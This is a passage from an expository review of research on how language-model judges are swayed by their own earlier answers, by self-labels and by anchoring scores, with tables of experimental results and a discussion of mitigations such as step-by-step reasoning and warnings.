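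Seeing its first answer raises Gemma's confidence in that answer, while opposing advice lowers it. After opposing advice, confidence in the first answer was 0.300 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.086 too high when it was visible. Gemma's confidence was closer to correct when the answer was visible, but only because one error offset another. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost that visibility gave, Gemma's confidence still moved twice as far as it should have in response to the advice.

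They found a similar pattern in three other models. They gave GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, a harder version of the questions to keep their accuracy comparable.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in changes when the answer was visible (points) | 19.4 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 24.5 |
| Rise in confidence from seeing the answer | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | not available |
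| Changes after opposing advice, answer hidden | 85.0% | 73.8% | 87.9% | 81.8% |
| Changes after opposing advice, answer visible | 39.2% | 39.2% | 83.8% | 36.2% |
| Movement relative to Bayes' rule, opposing advice | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 | not available |
| Movement relative to Bayes' rule, agreeing advice | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.08 | not available |

GPT-4o is the exception among these models. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible, so it strongly tended to keep an answer it could see. But one opposing opinion almost entirely overcame this tendency. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after disagreement (33.7%), and Kumaran and colleagues concluded that it couldn't follow the advice at all.

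### People lean towards agreeing evidence

People tend to make the opposite mistake with new evidence. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, which several of them had published in 2018, participants watched a cloud of moving dots and reported whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference line. They then watched a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two. They gave the second cloud more weight when it fitted their earlier choice than when it conflicted.

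In some trials, participants pressed a button after the first cloud without making a choice. Experimenters can't erase a choice from memory, so this is about as close as they can get to hiding a person's first answer. Making a choice also reduced participants' sensitivity to later evidence in general, compared with only pressing the button. Talluri and colleagues found the same effect when the evidence was a sequence of numbers.

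Other experiments suggest where the human bias comes from. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports that high confidence in a choice selectively amplifies the processing of evidence that agrees with it. According to *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, the brain registers conflicting evidence normally but uses it less in later decisions. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants gathered more information about the option they had already chosen, which made them more likely to stick with it even when it was wrong. This effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. A judge that receives a fixed transcript also has no control over what it sees, unlike one that can search for its own evidence.

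Gemma, by contrast, gave too much weight to opposing advice and about the right weight to agreeing advice. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that it had a choice-supportive bias without a *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour new evidence that agrees with one's view. But they could only test this properly with the first answer hidden, because when it was visible and the adviser agreed, confidence was mostly above 0.9 and had little room to rise. The evidence also differed, since the human participants judged the dots themselves while the model received someone else's opinion.

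### Copying, missing knowledge and ownership

A model might keep a visible answer because it copies the letter without considering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and in some runs replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. It must have been processing the question, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But the task was very easy, and a model that notices an obvious arithmetic error might still copy its answer when it is unsure, as judges often are on difficult cases.

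The model may also keep visible answers because it gives text in the prompt more weight than its stored knowledge. In the latitude questions, the prompt contained the first answer but not the facts needed to check it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore gave the model a list of 400 invented cities with their latitudes and asked about those. The model changed 33.2% of hidden answers and 17.2% of visible ones, so the bias toward keeping visible answers remained. This control is the most relevant to judging, because a judge usually has the case in its prompt.

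The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The model changed 33.2% of answers when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency, since a general bias towards any earlier answer would have appeared whichever model the answer was attributed to. Models may instead treat their own answers as more reliable than another model's, particularly as the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown.

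Gemma favoured visible answers on factual questions with four options as well as on questions about latitude. A statistical model fitted to the four-option results, with visibility as one input, closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics.

### When an earlier answer counts as evidence

Calling this a bias may seem unfair, since an earlier answer can record work that the model can no longer see. Suppose the judge in the chatbot example looked up the customer's order on its first pass and found that the shopper had already replied. If the second prompt contains the judge's score but not the order record, the score is the only trace of that fact, and a judge that ignored it would be discarding relevant information. The same is true when only the result of a long calculation is kept.

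Even if no information has been lost, a judge's first verdict can be useful as a second opinion, because when a judge reasons at length and its reasoning varies from run to run, two attempts are better than one. If the two attempts are equally reliable, they deserve equal weight (*w* = 0.5), so the judge wouldn't be justified in simply repeating its first score.

Neither defence works for Gemma's latitude answers. Gemma replied with a single letter and no written reasoning, and the second prompt repeated the whole question. It had the same knowledge both times, so seeing its first answer gave it no new information. The attribution control weakens the defence further, because a different model might know latitudes that Gemma doesn't, so its answer could contain new information, yet Gemma was more inclined to keep its own.

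The defence is more plausible for o1-preview, which reasons privately before it answers. Its first answer may have reflected reasoning that the second prompt left out, which could justify part of the 24.5-point drop in how often it changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't check whether it was overconfident because they had no access to its probabilities. GPT-4o is an intermediate case. When it received no advice, its confidence was 0.154 too low with its first answer hidden and 0.136 too high with it visible, so seeing the answer replaced underconfidence with a similar degree of overconfidence.

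An experimenter can rule out hidden work by planting the first answer. Armstrong (2026) did this in *Written Once, Read Differently* with 22 open-weight models of up to 73 billion parameters. Each model played a survey respondent who was asked two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong fixed the first answer as Yes or No and measured how this changed the odds of a Yes to the second. The planted answer shifted the second answer in every model.

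Armstrong also traced how this happens inside the models, which represent text as long lists of numbers. The difference between the numbers after a Yes and those after a No included a pattern shared across topics. Erasing it removed at least 83% of the effect in every model, while erasing a random pattern in the same layers left most of the effect in place. If a judge marks a conversation on several criteria in a row, its mark on one could similarly affect the next. But consistent answers to related questions are often sensible, and a model can't detect that someone else inserted the first one. The experiment shows that an answer can influence later ones even when no reasoning produced it, but not that the model should have ignored it.

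In ordinary conversations, a model's earlier answers can help or harm its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's past replies in real chats with a placeholder. This reduced the quality of later responses only modestly, although some requests depended on the earlier reply, such as a complaint that the second reference in a list was wrong. One-sentence summaries often worked better than the full replies. An automated check found that 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 responses carried over something unhelpful from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or code for a different task.

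When the experimenters replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 of the problems they retested disappeared. This suggests that the content of the replies caused the problems, not the length of the conversation. But the experimenters reran only responses that the check had already flagged, and some of those problems might have disappeared in any rerun. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) found that masking the earlier commitments of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, helped specifically when the model was anchored to its own wrong answer.

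This suggests that a pipeline should pass on the evidence from the first pass but not its verdict. In the chatbot example, the second prompt would include the order record but not the verdict of 2. The judge could then use the evidence without also giving weight to a verdict based on it.

### Ownership in newer models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. They showed six open-weight models an exam question with an answer, which appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models then rated how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence was 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on the measure used.

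The models rated their confidence in all four options on each question, both when the options appeared in the user's message and when they appeared as the model's own replies. Three quarters of these supposed replies were therefore wrong, and the models had not chosen most of them. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from about 135% to 243% across the three measures when the options appeared in the user's message, and from about 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's replies. If sycophancy were the main cause, the user's answers should have received the higher ratings.

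GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points, but the effect varied widely between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was only 1.5 points when the model stated its confidence as a percentage. That version of the test also changed the question from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may account for some of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. They tested only questions with objective answers and leave open whether the effect extends to more subjective tasks.

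Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence depends more on its commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right. If so, a judge that reports more confidence after reflection may only be more committed to its verdict.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked three models' confidence over five turns as they built on their own answers, and found no significant rise in any of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, mainly on open-ended questions, where its stated confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. This is weak evidence against a choice-supportive bias, because the study had only 15 observations per model, and confidence on factual and technical questions started at 98% or higher, so it had little room to rise.

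### Judges and authors

The closest experiments on judging are in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, which adds a random earlier score as metadata, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which varies who supposedly made the item under review. Neither hides and reveals a judge's real first verdict, so neither measures how large Kumaran's effect would be in a judge.

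Chae and colleagues had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because all the sets drew on the same prewritten sentences, a judge couldn't recognize its own writing style. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. But the average preference for their own sets fell to 0.003 points after the analysis accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge. This figure leaves out two judges that barely distinguished between sets, with at least 81% of their ratings falling on two adjacent scores.

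The preference returned when the prompt labelled who had chosen each set. Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, and it made no difference who had actually chosen it. All ten judges showed this preference, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.196 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

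This seems to conflict with the control by Yin and colleagues, in which telling Claude Opus 4.6 that a judgment was its own made almost no difference. But one answer in each of their pairs was wrong, whereas a set of story elements has no correct score. A label may influence the judge more when there is less evidence in the case itself.

Authorship also seems to matter little when a model considers a specific correction. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) collected drafts that broke an explicit instruction, such as to write entirely in capitals. For each draft, they found one edit that, according to a checking program, fixed a violation without causing another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from a different family judged the same edit in a new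 conversation.

Across 85 drafts and four mid-tier models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and a model that hadn't written it rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts. But the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison model. Rejection rates for the writers were between 13.7% and 17.5% in all four families, while those for the comparison models ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. A strict comparison model could therefore hide some defensiveness in the writer. Both models could see the draft, so the experiment tests the effect of having written it, not the effect of seeing it.

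When authors did reject a good edit, they said it was flawed in 38 of 39 cases and that they preferred the original in the other, according to a model that classified their reasons. Some of these objections may have been correct, because the program checked only the explicit instructions. One author complained that an edit to a limerick added the required name but spoiled the rhyme scheme. But an author could also have claimed to see a flaw in order to defend its draft, so the stated reasons don't establish why authors rejected the edits.

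## How an earlier score pulls a judge's next score

An earlier score can pull a judge's next score towards it, even if the earlier score was arbitrary. Psychologists call this *anchoring* and have studied it in people for half a century. One large experiment has now measured it in AI judges by showing them random earlier scores.

### The wheel and the dice

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, report the best-known demonstration that an earlier number can pull a later estimate. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel's number was unrelated to the question, so participants had no good reason to let it affect their answers.

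The gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors is 20/55, or 0.36. Psychologists call this ratio the *anchoring index*. For a judge with planted first scores, the same ratio gives *w*. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index for people is usually between 0.4 and 0.6.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals moved their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one experiment, they got the number by rolling two dice themselves.

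The same paper adapts the dice test to an AI decision model called Jev. The prompt described a shoplifting case and included the total from a roll of two dice, and Jev's average sentence changed with that total. Yet Jev had answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts at each. The questions, taken from the cognitive reflection test or modelled on it, each have an intuitive but wrong answer. A model can therefore be very good at rejecting intuitive wrong answers and still be influenced by an irrelevant number.

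### Why people stop short

The original explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value. In an example from Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, most people guessing when George Washington was elected president start from 1776, a date they know, and don't move far enough forward. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich say people fall short because they stop at the first value that seems plausible. If anything from 1779 to 1795 seems possible, someone who starts at 1776 will stop near 1779.

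*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) describes adjustment from an anchor as a repeated test in which a person asks whether the current estimate is good enough, moves it if not, and asks again. The estimate ends up near the anchor because people consider a wide range of values plausible and often have little motivation to keep adjusting. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people may avoid adjustments that feel too extreme.

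Strack and Mussweiler proposed a rival theory, *selective accessibility*, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). In most anchoring experiments, participants first say whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor. To answer, they consider whether the anchor might be right, which brings to mind evidence that supports it, and they then use that evidence for their own estimate. In the chatbot case, the scale measures how badly the chatbot lost the thread, so a 2 means it did fairly well. A judge considering whether an earlier 2 might be right would look for evidence of a mild problem. It would notice the usable instructions and the offer of a specialist, and give less attention to the ignored request, which fits a higher score. Its second score would be low because it had selected evidence that fit the first, without adjusting from 2 at all.

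Both theories have done badly in replications. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues ran four experiments with a test meant to identify selective accessibility and a fifth with a different method, and none supported the theory. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Bahník asked people for an example of the category they had just compared with an anchor, and reported that anchors did not bring matching examples to mind.

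The adjustment theory has problems too. FORRT's replication record for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. In the mixed one, people anchored reliably, but warning them in advance did not change how strongly they anchored, contrary to the original findings. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in a single direction away from an anchor. But *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that both mechanisms are real.

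Anchoring is a robust effect, but psychologists don't agree on what causes it. The term "anchoring-and-adjustment" describes a second score that falls between the judge's first score and the score it would have given without seeing the first, but a score in that range doesn't show that the judge reached it by adjusting.

### Eight judges and a random score

The main evidence on judges comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, by Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues. They had GPT-5.2 write answers to 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for work that was "competent but not exceptional", and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges then scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

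1. The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
2. The prompt also stated that the answer was a revision.
3. The prompt stated that the answer was a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a prior score.

The experimenters drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4. They used only failing scores because, in the pipelines they had in mind, a passing answer doesn't come back for another review. The text never changed, so a judge that assessed only the text would have given the same average score in all three conditions.

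They made 100 calls for every combination of judge, task, condition and temperature. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
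| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges scored the same texts lower, by 0.025 to 0.706 points, though for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. The eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no reliable change.

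A judge's susceptibility to an earlier score has no obvious relation to its size or quality. The smallest Llama's scores moved about ten times as far as the largest Llama's, while the middle one's hardly moved. Two of the strongest judges had the largest shifts. Claude's interval is wide because its shift varied a lot between texts. Small changes in score can also change how many answers pass when scores are near the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by 0.07 points, but its pass rate fell by 5.7 percentage points.

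Temperature made little difference, but the type of task mattered. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.338 points on factual questions, 0.322 on summaries, 0.282 on creative writing and only 0.047 on code review. Firm standards don't seem to explain why the anchor had so little effect on code review, because factual questions also have firm standards and showed the largest drop.

High starting scores can't fully explain the drop. A judge that gives almost everything a 5 can only go down, but Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of judge and task whose average without metadata was between 3 and 4.5, which left room for scores to rise. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227 points.

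### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

If a judge starts from the earlier score and adjusts, it should give a lower second score after a 1 than after a 3.9. In the weighted-average model, each extra point on the earlier score adds *w* points to the second score, so the slope of a line fitted to the results estimates *w*. A judge could instead react only to the fact that the earlier score was a failing one, for example by inferring that a text sent back for revision must have something wrong with it. Its score would then drop by the same amount whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9, and the slope would be zero.

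Kapetanovic and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4.1 with one creative-writing answer, at temperature 0, using prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice alone and 4.358 with a prior score. They also recorded the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to the digits 3, 4 and 5 just before it wrote the score. The probability of a 4 was 7.4% without metadata and almost 100% with any of the prior scores. It changed by just 0.0002 for each extra point on the prior score. The presence of a prior score seems to cause the jump, with almost no effect from its value.

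But the first digit is a coarse measure. The average of 4.358 means that GPT-4.1 was giving scores with decimals. Suppose the fresh score is 5 and *w*, the weight on the earlier score, is 0.25. The four prior scores should then produce second scores of 4.00, 4.25, 4.50 and 4.73, which all begin with a 4 and average 4.37, close to the observed figure. So the first digit could stay the same even if the judge gave the earlier score a quarter of the weight.

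Even a flat line for the full score wouldn't rule out adjustment. If people stop adjusting at the first plausible value, as Epley and Gilovich propose, their starting point shouldn't matter as long as it is below the plausible range. In the chatbot case, suppose the judge considers any score from 3 to 5 plausible. It would move up to 3 from either 1 or 2, so the line between those anchors would be flat, but it would stay at 5 if it started there. High prior scores would help to separate this kind of adjustment from a reaction to a failed review, but the experiment didn't include any.

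A second probe, on a summarization answer, gave the opposite result. The judge's average score fell from 4.245 without metadata to 3.817 with a prior score, and the slope of the second score against the prior score was 0.267. On the fitted line, a prior score of 1 leads to a second score of about 3.4, and a prior score of 3.9 leads to about 4.2, almost the same as with no metadata. The four prior scores average 2.475, which is 1.77 points below the fresh score, and the judge moved 0.43 points towards them, or 24% of the way. The slope and the drop in the average therefore give similar estimates of *w*, 0.267 and 0.24, as the weighted-average model predicts.

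This result is evidence that the size of the earlier score can matter, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Selective accessibility also predicts a slope, because a prior score of 1 would direct attention to worse faults than a prior score of 3. A judge would also produce a slope if it treated the earlier score as a second opinion and averaged it with its own. The probe covers only one judge and one text, and repeating it 100 times at temperature 0 provides little evidence about other texts.

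The Llama models add little. Llama 3.2 3B showed a small drop of 0.120 points on a similar probe, and the size of the prior score again had almost no effect on the digit probabilities. The two larger Llamas barely reacted to the metadata at all, so a flat slope for them is uninformative.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Experiments that give judges random scores on invented tasks show that judges can be anchored, but they don't show whether the anchor makes them wrong. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an earlier AI classifier, Llama 3 8B, had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

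GPT-4.1 reclassified the 222 errors, in some runs with the old wrong label in the prompt:

| GPT-4.1's second look at 222 errors | No metadata | Revision notice only | Old wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 21.62% | 22.97% | 11.26% |
| Repeated the old wrong label | 65.77% | 65.77% | 81.53% |
| Chose the other wrong label | 12.61% | 11.26% | 7.21% |

Corrections fell by almost half, from 48 messages to 25. The revision notice alone had no such effect, so something in the fuller metadata, most likely the label, caused the drop.

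The second row shows why a count of repeated errors can overstate anchoring. GPT-4.1 repeated the old label in 181 of the 222 cases when it could see it, but it also gave the same wrong label to 146 messages when it couldn't. Seeing the label therefore accounts for a net increase of 35, about a fifth of the repeated errors. The rest would probably have occurred anyway, perhaps because both models found the same messages misleading or because the human labelers drew a distinction that neither model made. Re-judging without the old label would roughly double the corrections here but still leave most of the errors in place.

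Anchors also made correct judgments wrong. The experimenters planted a wrong label on the 219 messages the old classifier had labeled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.26% without metadata to 68.49% with the planted label. Of the 167 messages it classified correctly without metadata, 17 switched to the planted label, a harm rate of 10.18% from these switches alone.

These figures don't measure whether showing the old label would help or hurt overall, because every label in the experiment was wrong. In the live system, about half of the old labels were right, and a right label in the prompt would presumably pull some wrong answers to the correct one. The net effect depends on how accurate the earlier verdicts are, and a classifier with 49.66% accuracy is a poor guide for a judge that gets 76% of the easier half right on its own.

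### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

The experiment tested two simple remedies on GPT-4.1. One instruction told the judge to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. On the summarization text, neither reduced the drop:

| Instruction | Score without metadata | Score with a prior score | Difference | Slope |
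|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the drop almost 50% larger and nearly doubled the slope, because it raised the score when the judge saw no metadata but barely changed it when the judge saw an earlier score. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, yet the judge still marked the text down by as much as before. The judge may have followed the instruction to ignore the number but still inferred from the metadata that the text had failed once. The warning also mentions prior scores and revisions, but it appeared in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

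The results on the compliance messages were better:

| | No instruction | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old errors corrected, no metadata | 21.62% | 36.94% | 29.73% |
| Old errors corrected, wrong label shown | 11.26% | 22.52% | 22.52% |
| Accuracy on the other messages, no metadata | 76.26% | 68.04% | 74.43% |
| Accuracy on the other messages, wrong label shown | 68.49% | 62.56% | 74.43% |

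With the warning, a planted wrong label no longer reduced accuracy, although the 95% interval runs from a 5.0-point loss to a 4.6-point gain. The old classifier's wrong labels still prevented some corrections. Step-by-step reasoning only partly improved GPT-4.1's judgment. It made the model disagree with the old classifier more often, which raised the correction rate on the classifier's errors but lowered accuracy on the messages the classifier had labeled correctly.

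A warning uses about 6% more tokens per call and step-by-step reasoning about 18%, which are both small increases. But a warning that works for one task may not work for another. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is simpler and removes the source of the problem.

### Whose score it was

The prior scores weren't the judge's own and came without reasons, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about reflection. A judge's own score might have a stronger effect, since the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested favoured a visible answer only when it appeared to be theirs.

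Research on people is divided on whether the source of an anchor matters. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich found that participants' spoken accounts described adjusting only from anchors they had come up with themselves. Simmons and colleagues later argued that the difference isn't fundamental because people also adjust from anchors others give them, but these adjustments are harder to detect when people are unsure which way to adjust.

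The metadata is also ambiguous, since a score next to the words "This is a revision" could easily belong to an earlier draft. The first score in a reflection step is more relevant because it concerns exactly the same text. The prompt also presented the random score as a genuine evaluation, so a judge that lowered its own score slightly wasn't necessarily being irrational. Someone who learns that a competent colleague gave an essay a 2 has a reason to look for faults. Even so, the experiment shows that the judgments weren't independent of the earlier score, which is what matters to a developer who relies on them as separate checks.

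Some developers use this dependence on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests prompts that show the judge a scored example from the same category to make its scoring more consistent. Because the example is a different piece of work, its score can show the judge how the scale is used without suggesting a verdict on the work being judged.

The third condition also added an attempt number and rearranged the metadata, so it differed from the second in more than the score. Isolating the score's effect would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place. The judges scored only one answer per task, and all eight date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

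### Where the pull arises inside a model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a matched control, which the judge experiment lacked. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions with numerical answers. The sentence contained a low number, a high number, or a string of Xs that took up the same space. Four models, 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama, chose from nine possible answers. Low numbers moved all four models' answers down and high numbers moved them up, so the numbers had an effect beyond that of adding a sentence.

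Owusu and colleagues then looked for the internal connections that carried the effect. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains many components that pass information to later ones. They ranked the connections between these components by how much each contributed to the anchor's advantage over the correct answer. To check the ranking, they ran the prompt without the anchor, kept the values of the top connections, and replaced those of all the others with values from the run with the anchor. If the model still behaved as it did without the anchor, the top connections were the ones that carried the effect.

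Low and high anchors worked through many of the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, and the connections found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. A remedy that blocked the effect of low scores might therefore block the effect of high scores too. It might stop working after further training, however, because connections found in a base model sometimes worked poorly in the version trained to follow instructions.

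The location of the anchor's influence varied between model families. Huang and colleagues had used a related method on Llama 3.1 8B with ten questions, and concluded that anchoring is shallow because the anchor had its influence before the middle layers. Owusu and colleagues also found that the important connections in Llama were early, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers, so anchoring may not be shallow in all models. They also cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not their own answers were right. If judges are similar, anchors will do the most damage on borderline cases, which are the ones a second look is supposed to help with.

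*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined models that, unlike those above, were acting as judges. They scored answers from 1 to 10 after the researchers added cues that left the content unchanged, such as a statement about what earlier reviewers thought. Each type of cue shifted the judge's internal state in a characteristic direction. When the researchers added that shift to a judge reading an answer without the cue, the score changed as if the cue were there. Subtracting the shift from a judge that had seen the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

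This is good evidence that such cues act on the scoring process itself and that the change in score isn't just noise. But Xu and colleagues didn't test numerical prior scores. They also found that replacing one cue's shift with another's weakened the effect by at least half, so an earlier score may well work through its own direction. Their results also show how much wording matters. A note that an answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 0.8 points on average, whereas the plain revision notice lowered GPT-4.1's score in the creative-writing probe.

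### Does longer reasoning weaken an anchor?

Many newer models write out private reasoning before they answer, which might help them correct for anchors. Huang and colleagues found some support for this when they tested 11 models on 100 questions. They counted a question as anchored if the effect was both statistically significant and fairly large. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions, 22.0% for Qwen3-235B and 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1, while the highest share was about 61%. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason privately, had a share of only 27.3%. The models also differed in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

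Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made a cleaner comparison of models with and without reasoning. He gave seven models from four families 30 management scenarios covering six biases, including five scenarios on anchoring. He tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off, and compared DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models with related models that didn't reason. He also requested different amounts of reasoning and recorded how much each model actually did.

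All seven models anchored on the irrelevant number, which moved their answers by an average of 16.3% of the scale, or more than one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Across the six biases, reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias in any model. Anchoring on its own didn't decline with more reasoning either.

The amount of reasoning requested often didn't match how much the models did. Claude went from zero to an average of 620 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their limits. The result therefore covers only fairly short reasoning, up to roughly 3,400 tokens. Five anchoring scenarios are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

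Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 1.5% of the scale, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it wasn't anchored, which seems at odds with Kraishan's result. Both can be true, because a model may mention a number when it is relying on it, while the instruction makes it mention every number regardless.

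A similar problem affects any study that compares long and short reasoning without controlling the length. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies estimates skewed by a model's own values, not by anchors. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold they disfavoured. The first estimate partly determined the length of the reasoning, so the correlation is not evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias. A judge's first score may likewise determine how hard the judge looks for another.

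Asking for a second answer doesn't reliably remove an anchor either. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave older OpenAI models questions from a prediction game, along with another player's guess. One question asked for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa, where it had been 68°F a week earlier. The other player's guess was 60°F in some prompts and 76°F in others. GPT-4's average answers to the two versions were 12.7 degrees apart, compared with 16 degrees between the guesses themselves. When Lou and Sun told it to reflect on its reasoning and correct it, the gap was 15.0 degrees. For GPT-4o, the gap went from 15.3 to 14.9 degrees. Reflection brought no significant improvement across their 12 questions of this kind. The models gave the guess far more weight than an unknown player's opinion deserves, even allowing that it could contain real information.

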